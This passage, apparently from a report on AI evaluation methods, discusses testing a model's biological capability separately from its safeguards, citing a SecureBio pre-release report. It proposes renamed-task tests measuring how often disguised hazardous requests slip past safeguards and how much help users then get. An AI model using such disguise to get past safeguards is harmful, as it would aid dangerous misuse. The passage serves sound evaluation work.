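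Evaluators need to measure a model's capability separately from its safeguards. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of one underlying model with all, some or none of its safeguards enabled. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models, but no distinct jump. Adding renamed tasks to these tests would show how often the model recognises a hidden subject, how often the safeguards detect it, and how much help a user gets when the model recognises it but the safeguards miss it. Evaluators should also run the same safeguards on legitimate renamed work to count false alarms.

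Evaluators can test all of this on harmless projects that have about as many steps as a harmful one, a similar mix of calculation and specialist knowledge, and similarly slow feedback. To judge how closely the two resemble each other, they would still need specialists who know where people usually fail.
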